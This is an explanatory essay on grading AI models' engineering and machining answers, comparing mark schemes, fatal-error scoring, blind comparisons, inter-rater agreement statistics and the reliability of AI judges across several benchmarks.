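A pass means that the file met the listed requirements under the conditions the software models. How likely a passing design is to be right depends partly on which mistakes the list covers. Suppose that of 1,000 designs, 300 are right, 500 break a listed requirement, and 200 are wrong only in ways that nobody listed. A verifier that applies the list without error rejects the 500 and passes the rest, so 60% of the designs it passes are right. If only 100 of the wrong designs broke a listed requirement, the same verifier would pass 900 designs, and 33% of them would be right, barely more than the 30% before any check.

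Writing the list of requirements takes expertise. Engineers chose the properties and tolerances for EngiWorld, AI turned them into code, and the engineers reviewed the result. A non-expert can run the finished verifier and trust it to measure accurately. They can also write requirements shown plainly on a drawing, such as the length of the pin. But someone who doesn't know that a gear needs fastening to its shaft won't notice when the list omits that requirement.

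A non-expert who borrows an expert's verifier also needs to know which job it was written for. A checklist for a decorative pin might ignore the ±0.002 tolerance on the shank, while one for a pin that has to slide into a bearing would need to include it. The same file could pass both checklists, but only a pass on the one written for the customer's job would be useful.

With a complete list of the pin's dimensions, a machinist would still have to judge the model's answers about the tailstock, chatter and clamping, because those answers are in its written plan, which has no geometry to measure. Experts often use a mark scheme to judge such plans.

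## How do experts grade engineering answers?

A machinist can do most of the grading work before any model answers, by deciding the right answers or writing a mark scheme that a program can apply. They can then reuse that work on thousands of answers. Alternatively, they can wait for the answers, then read each one or compare them in pairs. This takes time for every answer, but works better when a model proposes a plan that nobody expected.

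### Questions with one right answer

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. In *FORGE*, Jian, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed 18 models images of manufactured parts and asked, for example, which of several screws, washers and nuts didn't belong in an assembly. Each part had its own option letter, so a program could mark the answer by checking the letter. The researchers also didn't need an expert to find the correct answer to many of the questions, because they combined 3D scans of single parts into a batch and their software recorded which part was the odd one out.

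Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model would have thought to check the washers. That requires an open question and an expert to decide what counts as a complete answer. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 377 such questions about 107 large engineering drawings, 45 of them mechanical and the rest from architecture and transport. Annotators with engineering backgrounds decided what someone might need to find out from each drawing, which evidence on the sheet would settle it, and what the answer had to include. Language models helped draft the questions and answers. The annotators then checked every draft against the drawing, and rewrote or dropped it if the answer was incomplete or if the question was ambiguous or gave the answer away.

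An answer scores only if everything essential in it is right, so a correct diameter attached to the wrong hole gets no credit. AI models acted as judges, comparing each answer with the reference answer. Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 52.65% across the three fields and 58.81% on the mechanical drawings. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.47% on mechanical drawings but only 35.11% on architecture and 31.77% on transport.

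Li and colleagues also sorted a sample of the errors by where the model first went wrong. In only 12.1%, the model first misread a number, symbol or piece of text. In 47.3%, it found the right objects but misunderstood how they were related, such as which features were connected or which views showed the same thing. A non-expert who checks that every number in an answer appears on the drawing would miss most errors of the second kind.

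### Finding faulty questions and answers

Having experts check every question limits the size of a test. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) used AI for more of the work in *MechVQA* and produced 20,778 questions about 3,281 mechanical drawings. AI models first listed what each drawing contained, including its views and technical requirements, and graduate students with mechanical training then corrected the lists. In an audited portion, the students had to change the number of views in 41.6% of cases, the technical requirements (such as heat treatment) in 43.7%, and the category of part in only 1.0%. Without these corrections, many reference answers based on the lists would have been wrong.

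For other questions, one AI model wrote a draft and a different model checked it. The checker could accept the question, rewrite it or reject it as unanswerable. It looked for faults such as asking about a symbol that wasn't on the drawing, or confusing the letter that marks a datum (a surface from which other features are measured) with the letter that labels a cutaway view. Several models then answered each remaining question, and Kou and colleagues kept it only if a clear majority agreed. The majority's answer became the reference answer, and experts audited a sample of the results.

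A majority of models can give the same wrong answer, for instance if they all miss the same faint line. A model that detected the line would then be marked wrong. The vote also removes questions on which the models disagree, and many of those are probably the hard ones. Both problems favour models that answer like the ones that voted.

The best general-purpose model, GLM-4.6V, scored 78.91%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 77.28% and GPT-5 with 75.44%. A small model that Kou and colleagues had trained on other questions from the same collection reached 84.85%. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 41.00% on the mechanical drawings in *LED-BENCH*, but that test deliberately used drawings that required more reasoning. Its marking was also stricter, whereas Kou and colleagues' judges could accept an answer that was "basically correct". The lower score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models got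 worse at reading drawings. Either score means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions and the marking rules.

Some of the most trustworthy reference answers in Kou and colleagues' collection concern errors that experts planted. The experts opened drawings in CAD software and deleted a necessary dimension, added a redundant one or entered a wrong size. They then asked what was wrong with the drawing, and they knew the answer because they had made the error themselves. A machinist could do the same with the pin by deleting the dimension that fixes the distance from the hole to the tip. A model fails if it plans the drilling without mentioning that this dimension is missing.

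Experts can also write wrong options that show why a model failed. Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *CivilCADBench* (2026) has 2,183 questions about civil engineering drawings, and three civil engineers reviewed every one. The typical wrong option assigns a real value from the drawing to the wrong object. For the pin, it might be "The head is 0.250 inch across." Many questions have several correct options, and a model must pick all of them and no others. With six options, of which one to four are correct, there are 56 possible sets, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of being right.

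The best score on these questions was over 93%. But when Zheng and colleagues asked models to design a new sheet by adapting an existing one, the best model got only 48% of the changed values right. A test of reading, however carefully experts wrote it, could badly mislead someone who needs a new design.

### Right answers in the wrong words

Comparing an AI's answer with a reference answer can go wrong even when the reference is correct. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) paired 2,056 diagrams from U.S. military repair manuals with the parts tables printed beside them, which served as the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied the tables into files, and people who checked a sample of 50 found that 819 of the 830 entries were right.

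The researchers gave four models 494 of the diagrams without the tables and asked for a list of the numbered parts, with a description of each. They marked the descriptions by word overlap. The measure, called F1, combines P, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, with R, the share of the reference's words that are in the model's description:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

One manual lists a part as "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE", and a model called it a "self-locking nut". If we ignore commas and capitals, both of the model's words are in the reference, so P is 1. Two of the reference's three words are in the model's description, so R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. But the definition in *Enginuity* only converts the text to lower case and splits it at spaces. The commas stay attached to the reference's words, so "nut," doesn't match "nut", "self-locking," doesn't match "self-locking", and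 a sensible description scores zero.

Kumar and colleagues also used software that converts each description into numbers representing its meaning and measures how close those numbers are. This gave scores two to six times as high as word overlap did. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 0.179 to 0.360, and that of Google's Gemma 4 from 0.034 to 0.190. The researchers concluded that word overlap understates what models can do with technical descriptions.

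That is probably right, but the higher scores don't measure the models' true ability either. "Left bracket" and "right bracket" are close in meaning, but a mechanic who ordered the wrong one would have to send it back. The models also couldn't see the tables, and a diagram may not show whether a nut is self-locking, so some of the low score may come from asking for information that wasn't in the image.

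The measure for finding parts had the opposite weakness, because models lost no marks for listing part numbers that weren't on the diagram. They listed 61–87% of the numbers that were there, but a program that answered "1 to 100" for every diagram would also have scored very well. Checking what score a program could get without looking at the images helps show whether a marking rule can be trusted.

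For a second, smaller test, an expert wrote 60 questions about 12 of the diagrams, and the models also received the parts tables. Some questions asked for a part number, while others required reasoning, such as working out which hardware a mechanic must replace during a repair. The expert also explained why each answer was right, and the AI judges could use these explanations when a model worded its answer differently. The judges gave the models average scores of 2.60 to 3.20 out of 5.

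When the prompt asked for observations before the answer, Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the judges' scores and GPT-5.2 Chat came first on word overlap. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-5.2's short, literal answers, which share more words with the reference than Claude's longer ones do. They also caution that 60 questions are too few to rank the models reliably by the judges' scores.

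### A mark scheme for lathe plans

Reference answers work best when a question has one right answer, but a part usually has several good machining plans. A mark scheme instead lists conditions that any good plan should meet.

Andy, who co-founded Amodo, built his lathe-planning test over a weekend in the first half of 2026. He gave models an engineering drawing and told them to write the plan in JSON, a text format with labelled entries. For the pin, one step might have entries for the operation (turning), the tool, the finished diameter, and the cut's start and end points. A program can then look up the diameter of the last cut without interpreting a paragraph about it.

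Andy wrote about 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks for each of his two questions. Some concern the order of work, such as whether rough cuts come before finishing cuts. Others concern numbers, such as whether a finished diameter is within tolerance. A plan's score is the percentage of checks it passes. A plan with two rough cuts and a plan with five can both pass the check on order, so the mark scheme allows some freedom that a single reference plan wouldn't.

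The required format can limit that freedom. If it has no entry for a box tool, a model can't propose one for the pin, even if it would be suitable. Andy repeatedly reworked the prompts, checks and tools to make sure he recorded real machining errors without giving hints. He says the scoring is imperfect but catches most mistakes.

None of the models produced a fully working plan for the second, harder part. Many responses couldn't be scored because the models, especially Claude Opus 4.6, seemed to get lost in long reasoning. Such a response is useless to someone who wants a part, but it isn't evidence that the model would have chosen the wrong tool. A fair report would therefore count unscorable responses separately from bad plans.

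The models got a lot right. They mostly put the operations in the correct order, usually aimed for the middle of the tolerance band, and withdrew the tailstock before parting off so that the part wouldn't get trapped. Andy's drawings also included an unusually short centre hole, and his format let models flag anything the designer should review. Gemini flagged the hole but still planned it as drawn, which is what a good machinist might do.

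The errors were often small omissions. A turning cut should continue at least 2 mm past the end of the part to leave room for the parting tool, but most models usually stopped short of that. On the harder part, they sometimes mixed up the 12 mm and 8 mm diameters. They also left out steps, such as adding tailstock support, that they had shown they could do correctly.

Self-review didn't raise the scores, however much guidance the models got. Andy showed the models their plans and the full history, and let them make changes before submitting. He tried this with no guidance, with an instruction to consider the order, parameters, tools and cutting directions, and with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. The test covered only two questions, which is too few to rule out a small benefit.

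Experts can test a mark scheme before they use it. Zheng and colleagues introduced ten kinds of fault into each of 232 correct drawing files to see whether their scoring program would detect them. Faults such as a changed digit lowered the score, while moving the whole drawing by 3 mm, which is harmless, left it at 98.6 out of 100. A machinist could move the hole in a good plan for the pin and see whether any check fails. They should also try a good plan that uses a different method, which ought to pass.

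### Ten checks for the pin

Here is a short mark scheme for the aluminium pin. A real one would be longer, but ten checks are enough to show what a percentage score can leave out.

| | Check | If the plan fails | Is the pin scrap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bar is big enough for the pin, the grip and the parting cut | The metal runs out | Yes |
| 2 | Something keeps the shank from bending under the tool | The shank's thickness varies | Very likely |
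| 3 | The head gets a rough cut before its finishing cut | The surface may be rougher | No |
| 4 | The shank ends up 0.248 to 0.252 inch across | It is too thick or too thin | If too thin |
| 5 | The pin ends up 2.99 to 3.01 inches long | It is too long or too short | If too short |
| 6 | The head ends up 0.49 to 0.51 inch across | It is too wide or too narrow | If too narrow |
| 7 | The spindle isn't needlessly slow | The job takes longer | No |
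| 8 | The plan uses a collet or three-jaw chuck, not a four-jaw one | Setting up takes longer | No |
| 9 | The hole crosses the shank a quarter inch from the tip | The hole is in the wrong place | Yes |
| 10 | The clamp leaves that spot clear for the drill | The drill hits the clamp | Very likely |

Suppose a model's plan passes every check except the fourth, because its last cut takes the shank down to 0.240 inch. The plan scores 90%, but the shank is 0.008 inch below its lower limit, and the machinist can't put the metal back. Another plan scores only 70% because it skips the rough cut on the head, runs the spindle too slowly and uses a four-jaw chuck. The customer still gets a usable pin from that plan, a little later.

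The seven checks where a failure can scrap a pin could carry more weight. If they counted five points each and the other three counted one point each, the first plan would get 33 of 38 points, or 87%, and the second would get 35, or 92%. This ranks the plans correctly, but a reader could still take 87% to mean that the first plan is worth following.

### Averages and fatal errors

A fatal error stops a plan from producing an acceptable part, while a minor one only makes the job slower or the result a little worse. To keep a good average from hiding a fatal error, the grader can multiply:

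score = F × (checks passed / total checks)

F is 0 if the plan contains a fatal error and 1 otherwise. The plan with the 0.240-inch shank now scores zero, while the slow plan keeps its 70%. Gao and colleagues' all-criteria rule for engineering files is harsher because even a minor failure results in a score of zero.

Andy's advice is close to the fatal-error rule. He says a plan generally needs to score 100% to guarantee a good part, although a few plans that scored above 95% had only minor faults, such as skipping a rough cut where there was little metal to remove. But most of his checks are hard requirements, and he found that a plan scoring between 95% and 100% usually contained at least one error that would make it fail.

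An average also doesn't show how many plans are perfect. Suppose a model passes 98% of the checks in a 40-check mark scheme. If its failures are independent, about 45% of its plans (0.98^40) pass every check. But Andy found that failures come in groups, since a forgotten tailstock also makes later checks fail. If every mistake causes four failures and no plan has more than one mistake, 80% of the plans are perfect at the same 98% average. Anyone who wants to know how often a model's plans are fully correct therefore needs to ask for that figure.

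Some tests combine the two approaches. In *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), AI agents build 3D models of parts, and a program gives partial credit for being close to the right shape. But if any of the part's overall dimensions is off by 10% or more, the shape score drops to zero. This rule only catches errors in overall size, so a pin missing its hole would still pass it.

The best system in that test, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 84.66% on the 40 parts it had to build from engineering drawings. Chen and colleagues point out that their main score isn't a success rate, so the system might have built 34 parts perfectly and failed completely on six, or been about 85% right on all 40.

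The fatal-error rule has drawbacks too. A model that used to make six fatal errors per plan and now makes one still scores zero, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the progress. The rule also penalizes an easily fixed error as heavily as one that ruins the whole approach. A machinist who noticed the 0.240 would change it to 0.250, but a non-expert probably wouldn't notice it, so the plan is useless to them.

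Someone also has to decide which errors are fatal, and the answer depends on what the pin is for.

### Reading each answer

A machinist can usually read a single plan faster than they can write and test a mark scheme. Suppose reading a plan takes half an hour, and preparing a mark scheme with a program to apply it takes ten hours. With these invented numbers, the mark scheme starts to save time after 20 plans. Three attempts by each of 11 models would produce 33 plans, enough to justify it.

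Karvonen graded this way, reading the models' plans as a machinist with his own plan for the brass part. It helps experts to write their plan before reading the model's, because they then have to think about how to hold the part before seeing a confident suggestion, and are more likely to notice if the model's plan leaves something out. But they may mark down a good method because it isn't theirs. To guard against this, they can write down what would physically go wrong at each step they reject. If nothing would go wrong and they would just do it differently, the step should pass.

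Reading plans can reveal errors that nobody listed. The ten checks for the pin don't mention the extra centre hole that a tailstock needs, so a plan that included the hole could score 100%. A careful machinist would ask the customer about the hole, and could then add an eleventh check for the next plan. An expert who reads a few plans before finishing the mark scheme will probably write a better scheme.

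A reader can also explain why an answer failed, which helps the user decide what to do next. Karvonen separated mistakes in seeing the part from mistakes in physical reasoning. Trying again with a sharper image might help if the model misread the drawing, but is unlikely to help if it read the drawing correctly and still put the clamp over the hole.

### Comparing two answers blind

Experts can also compare two answers and say which is better, without being told who or what produced them. This suits work that is hard to grade with a checklist, such as a design report. The expert doesn't need to decide what a score of 7 out of 10 means.

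OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, tests models on tasks based on experienced professionals' real work in 44 occupations, including mechanical and industrial engineering. Graders from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and decide which is better or whether they are equally good. A model's win over a professional means more than a win over another model would.

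A preference doesn't show that either answer is good enough. In a blind comparison of o3's and Gemini's plans for the brass part, an expert could have picked a winner even though both plans would have failed. To find out whether either plan is good enough, an organiser can also ask the expert about each one separately, "Would you make the part from this?"

The graders also need enough information to compare the answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the 3DCodeBench test assesses 3D models made in the graphics program Blender partly by asking people which of two they prefer. People can judge by eye which of two chairs looks more like a chair, but they can't see that one pin's shank is 0.240 inch across and another's is 0.250. An expert comparing the pins would need their dimensions, because a preference based on pictures alone would be nearly worthless.

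Small sets of comparisons can easily mislead. Suppose experts prefer model A in 24 of 40 comparisons, or 60%. If the two models were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, A would still win at least 24 about 13% of the time. The chance of at least 60 wins out of 100 would be about 3%.

Hiding who wrote each answer keeps a model's reputation, or the expert's own expectations, from swaying the comparison. It works less well if the expert can still recognize the source. One model may always open with a summary, for example, and a human may write "see me about the chuck". Putting all the answers into the same format and shuffling them makes the sources harder to guess, but whoever does this mustn't change the content, for instance by filling in a missing dimension.

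### What to give the expert

A non-expert who has found a willing machinist should hand over the following material.

- **The image:** send the original file, not a screenshot, and say whether the model received the same version. When Li and colleagues gave four models enlarged sections of each drawing along with the whole sheet, their average score rose from 36.38% to 49.34%. If the model saw only a small, blurred copy, the expert may blame it for missing something it had no chance of reading.
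- **The full prompt:** include any earlier messages and standing instructions. In *Enginuity*, GPT-5.2 Chat listed 60.8% of the part numbers when asked directly and 81.7% when the prompt set out the steps to follow. The expert also needs to know whether the prompt named the machines available, since a plan that requires a lathe with a tailstock is no use to a shop without one.
- **Every attempt:** number them and include the bad ones, the refusals and any that stopped halfway. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs on the same drawings in *LED-BENCH* scored 54.15%, 53.79% and 50.02%, and single answers can differ much more than averages over hundreds of questions. If the expert can't read them all, they should pick some at random rather than let the non-expert choose the best-looking.
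- **The model's exact version and settings:** record the date, the reasoning level and any tools the model could use. A product name isn't always enough, because companies can change the model behind it without notice. The model that Li and colleagues report as GPT-5.5 was reached through a label that meant only "the latest chat model".

The last item should go in a separate file that the expert opens after grading. An expert can see that a drill will hit a clamp without knowing which company made the model. Once the grades are fixed, someone else can use the version and settings to repeat the test.

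## How reliable are the grades, and can an AI model give them instead?

Two machinists who grade the same plan for the pin may disagree about whether it would work. If that happens often, a grade depends as much on who gave it as on the plan. Researchers therefore have several experts grade the same answers and measure how far they agree. They can also measure how far an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers, agrees with the experts. AI judges are attractive because they cost far less than machinists.

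### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can mislead because two graders can often agree by chance. Suppose two machinists grade 100 machining plans, most of them bad. Each fails 90, and they give the same verdict on 90. Two people who each failed 90% of the plans at random would agree on about 82% of them, because they would both fail 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both pass 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

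κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two machinists get (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Their kappa is low because they often disagree about which plans pass. They agreed on failing 85 plans and passing 5, and each passed another 5 that the other failed, so when one passed a plan, there was only a 50% chance that the other did too. If each had failed half the plans, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

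The correction for chance can also make good agreement look poor. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) had experts review the programs that generate questions for their test of engineering calculations. The experts approved almost every program, but their kappa, in a version for more than two graders, was only 0.589. AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.914. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the near-universal approval. For the two machinists, AC1 would be 0.88.

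Percentage agreement is hard to interpret without the pass rate. In *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026), five annotators judged 125 CAD models that AI systems had made from written descriptions, and their consensus was that 98 passed. An AI judge that passed everything would have agreed with the annotators 78.4% of the time, with a kappa of zero. *Learning Hierarchical and Geometry-Aware Graph Representations for Text-to-CAD* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and human experts agreed on 93.37% of the CAD results they both graded. Kappa would be 0.87 if both had passed half the results, but 0.63 if both had passed 90%.

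### How many answers it takes

Suppose an AI judge gives the same verdict as a machinist on 16 of 20 plans. They agree on 80% of this sample, but the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate across all plans runs from about 58% to 92%. With 160 matches out of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%.

Some published work uses samples of 20. *MUSE* (2026), a test of multi-part CAD models, compared its AI judge with four human raters on 20 designs.

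These intervals assume that the plans are independent, which they often aren't. If the 20 plans cover only five parts, a judge that misunderstands one part may misgrade all four of its plans. A standard correction gives the number of independent plans that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of plans, m is the number per part, and ρ measures how similar the results for the same part are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 20 plans give as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval widens to about 45–95%.

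Adding graders doesn't increase the number of designs being graded. In *TO-Agents* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored sets of 50 designs for load-bearing parts, with each set made up of five revisions from each of ten runs. Pairing each person's score with the AI's gave 200 pairs per set, but someone who treated these as 200 separate designs would be far too confident in the result.

### How often experts agree

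*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between experts grading AI answers in law and finance. For each of 1,100 tasks, a professional wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. On 101 of the tasks, two experts marked which criteria the answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met. Their kappa was 0.589, which would mean they agreed on about 79% of the criteria if the answers met half of them.

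Overall marks can vary much more. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. The pass mark is 4, so a gap that size could easily decide whether a student passed.

Engineers agreed much more closely when they looked for the cause of a wrong calculation. Three experts read each of 137 wrong answers to Gull and colleagues' questions and sorted them into categories such as a wrong formula or an arithmetic slip, with a kappa of 0.912. In a calculation, an expert can usually point to the line where the number went wrong. Two machinists arguing over whether the tailstock will bow the shank have no such line, so they may well agree less. Karvonen and Andy each graded alone, so their tests don't measure agreement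 between graders.

Experts can also agree and be wrong. Two machinists who trained in the same shop might both reject Karvonen's deep-cut method because neither has tried it. To test experts against known faults, Gull and colleagues hid four defective programs among the 30 that each expert reviewed. Every expert rejected all four. The experts also solved a problem from each program by hand before they saw its answer. Of their 504 results, 45 differed from the program's by more than 1%, so one expert's calculation may not be enough to establish a reference answer.

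### AI judges with an expert's criteria

Akyürek and colleagues gave AI judges the same criteria and answers as the experts. GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts and o4-mini had 0.603, slightly above the 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower average, 0.535. On another measure of agreement, the experts agreed with each other slightly more than any of the three models agreed with them. By either measure, the best AI judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did.

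The judges could do this because an expert had already put the necessary knowledge into the criteria. Each criterion had to cover one point and include everything a grader needed to decide it. For the pin, a machinist might write "The finished shank is between 0.248 and 0.252 inch across." A judge that knows nothing about lathes can find the diameter in the plan and check it against that range. If the machinist instead wrote "The plan supports the shank adequately", the judge would have to know what adequate support is.

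A kappa of 0.60 also leaves plenty of disagreement about a single answer. If a judge agrees with the machinist on 80% of criteria, and its disagreements are independent, it matches the machinist on all ten criteria in a mark scheme only 11% of the time. If the judge tends to err in both directions, many of these disagreements cancel out in a model's average score over hundreds of plans. But someone with only one plan could still be relying on a wrong verdict about the position of the hole.

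Nagl and colleagues found similar agreement in German law. They gave their AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, a reference solution and a detailed marking guide, and its kappa with human graders was 0.60 on 45 exam solutions. Two AI judges from different companies also passed a statistical test for replacing one human reviewer, but only on solutions that people had written, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to grade AI answers.

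### Asking an AI model whether an answer is right

A non-expert usually has no mark scheme but can still paste a plan into another AI model and ask whether it is correct. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of judging in *UQ*, using 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The AI judge therefore had no reference answer.

The judge worked in three stages. First, it guessed the question from the answer alone and compared its guess with the real question, to catch answers that did not address what was asked. It then looked for errors of fact and logic, and finally decided whether the answer was correct and complete. An answer had to pass all three stages, each with repeated checks.

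The AI judge passed answers to 144 questions. Human reviewers, either specialists or the people who had asked the questions, managed to check the answers to 91 of these and accepted only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited references that didn't exist, which the AI judge had failed to detect.

To measure the judges' errors, Nie and colleagues also ran them on 500 answers to very hard exam questions, with the answer key hidden. Their published percentages imply that 65 of the answers were right and 435 were wrong:

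| AI judge | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simply asked whether the answer is correct | 59 of 65 | 386 of 435 | 13% |
| Five models with a more detailed prompt, all of which must approve | 21 of 65 | 63 of 435 | 25% |
| Two models using the three stages, both of which must approve | 16 of 65 | 24 of 435 | 40% |

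Claude's approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct, because Claude approved 445 of the 500 answers. Even when five models all approved an answer, it was wrong three times out of four.

The most precise judge, in the last row, passed only 5.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 10% for the machinist in the earlier invented example. But most of the answers the judge passed were still wrong, because only 13% of all the answers were right. It gave the correct verdict 85.4% of the time, while a judge that rejected everything would have been correct 87% of the time. Its kappa with the answer key works out to only 0.23.

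The missing criteria don't fully explain these results, because the questions were also deliberately hard. If the same judge graded machining plans with the same error rates, and 30% of the plans were correct, 66% of the plans it passed would be correct. It would also reject three-quarters of the correct plans. Newer models may judge better than these 2025 ones.

Nie and colleagues found that simple AI judges scored their own answers too high, and often those of other models from the same company. Someone who wants a second opinion on o3's plan should therefore ask a model from another developer. The three-stage judge largely removed this bias. Model rankings also changed unpredictably from judge to judge, so a ranking based on one AI judge could put the wrong model first.

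### Judges that had the correct answer

An AI judge can go wrong even when it has a reference answer. In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on medical diagnoses. Each judge received the patient's case, the marking guide, the correct diagnosis and the model's whole answer. Two physicians and two senior medical interns had already scored 142 of the answers at 0.25 or lower out of 1. The researchers counted how often a judge gave one of these answers 0.75 or more.

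GPT-4o-mini, the strictest judge, passed 68 of the 142, or 47.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B passed 80 of the 141 it scored, and Llama-3.1-8B passed 126 of 142. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which specializes in medicine, passed all 138 it scored.

In one case, a model's reasoning included signs of a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, the correct diagnosis, but its final answer put the blockage in the intestine. The experts gave the diagnosis no marks, while AI judges gave it full marks. A judge could make the same mistake with a machining plan that explains at length why a slender shank needs support but leaves the tailstock out of the steps.

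The four judges were small or old, so these figures don't show how a leading 2026 model would do. They also scored broad qualities, such as clinical plausibility, on a five-point scale, while the judges in *PRBench* answered yes or no to specific criteria. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI judges agreed best with people on yes/no questions that left little room for interpretation. A narrow question from a machinist may therefore help an AI judge more than a complete plan from a machinist would.

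### Checking engineering calculations

Gull and colleagues' test comes closer to machining, but its questions are text only, so it can't show whether a model reads an image correctly. Experts wrote 150 programs covering mechanical, civil, electrical, chemical and industrial engineering. Each program generates a problem with new numbers and calculates the answer and every intermediate value. The current version of the study tests 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

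Ordinary software does most of the grading. It compares the final answer with the correct one, searches the working for the intermediate values, and recalculates any arithmetic it can read. If it can't find an intermediate value, an AI judge looks for it. The judge receives the correct value, so it doesn't have to solve the problem. Three experts labelled 300 answers step by step, and the software's verdict on the final answer matched theirs 93% of the time.

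Most of the mistakes that the arithmetic check flags are real. Experts reviewed 189 steps that it had flagged in correct answers and found that 171 (90.5%) were real mistakes. If an answer about the pin gave (4 × 200) / 0.25 as 2,300, software like this would flag the line, because the result is 3,200.

A report that flags no errors is much weaker evidence. Even with an AI judge reviewing the remaining steps, the checks found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in answers with correct results. Gull and colleagues also planted misstated rules in 60 answers with correct results. The software flagged none of them, and four AI judges each caught at most about a third. For example, an answer about the pin might define cutting speed as the distance the tool travels along the bar each minute, but still use the correct formula and get 3,200. A non-expert who applied that definition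 to the next job would set the wrong speed.

AI judges also missed faults in the test itself. Before the experts reviewed the 150 programs, three AI judges screened them, and the researchers revised the ones the judges flagged. After the revisions, 147 passed. In the first round of expert review, most of the experts rejected 15 of those 147.

A program can compute the answer to each of these problems, so the grading is unusually dependable. But the problems don't include decisions such as how to support the pin's shank.

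### Making the criteria clearer

AI judges may disagree because the criteria are ambiguous, so rewriting the criteria might help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five judges from three companies. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. They hid the human grades from Claude and used them only to evaluate the result.

On summaries of news articles, the judges agreed with each other more. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, rose from about 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting an equal number of randomly chosen criteria had little effect, so the gain depended on which criteria the editor rewrote. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance.

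This can happen with the pin. Suppose a criterion reads "The plan keeps the shank from bending", and five AI judges disagree about whether Karvonen's deep-cut method meets it, since that method relies on the thick uncut bar for support. An editor could end the disagreement by changing the criterion to "The plan uses a tailstock", which is clearer but tests for a particular tool instead of whether the shank bends. All five judges would then fail the deep-cut plan, although a machinist might pass it.

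Expert knowledge can improve AI judges where rewording alone doesn't. Goldfarb and colleagues built AI judges from standards that experts helped write, then adjusted the judges until they reproduced experts' grades. These judges beat ordinary AI models on every measure when rating the quality of news sources. The researchers' company has an interest in the result, so an independent test would be more convincing.

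### AI judges of engineering designs

Engineers have tried AI judges on early design sketches, which normally take experts a lot of time to rate. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2025) used sketches of milk frothers that two experts and three trained novices had rated. The best AI judge, based on OpenAI's o1, was given descriptions of nine designs with an expert's ratings before it rated a new sketch. It reached expert-level agreement on how unique the designs were and how well they were drawn.

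In a later paper with a similar title, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) added a second set of sketches and a judge based on o3. On every quality, the best AI judges agreed with experts more closely than two of the three trained novices did. For uniqueness, creativity and drawing quality, their agreement with experts came close to the experts' agreement with each other, and sometimes exceeded it. The researchers don't claim this for usefulness or technical goodness, which the experts also rated.

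The experts' opinion is a reasonable standard for creativity, because no measurement could overrule it. But manufacturability can be checked, so if two experts and an AI judge all rate a frother as easy to make and nobody can mould it, they are all wrong. Judges can also give the same score for different reasons, a risk that *Exploring Human and Language Model Alignment in Perceived Design Similarity* raises about rating scales.

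Results for structural designs are mixed. In *TO-Agents*, an AI judge scored parts that software had shaped by removing unneeded material. On one set of designs, it differed from the four human reviewers only slightly more than they differed from each other. On the other, its scores tended towards the middle of the five-point scale. The most common disagreement, in 31 of the 200 pairs of human and AI scores, was a human score of 2 and an AI score of 3, which could make a "poor" design look "acceptable" to someone deciding what to build.

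*MUSE* used an AI judge to assess from pictures whether a multi-part design would work. Its researchers acknowledge that such a judge can't verify how a real assembly performs, and nobody had manufactured their reference designs. High agreement between the AI judge and human raters would only have shown that both drew the same conclusions from the pictures.

AI judges may also fail to answer the question they are asked. *VisionQ* (2026) asked 21 of them to compare images from different computer-vision methods on a named criterion. Their choices depended far more on the images than on the criterion, and they changed some answers when the options appeared in a different order. A non-expert who asks an AI model to choose between two machining plans can check whether order affects its choice by asking again in a new conversation with the plans swapped. If the model picks a different plan, they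 should ignore both answers.

### Debate and AI-written critiques

An AI model can also help a person judge by giving them arguments. In a debate, two models defend different answers, and a person who knows less than the models picks the winner. This should help if false claims are harder to defend than true ones against an equally capable opponent.

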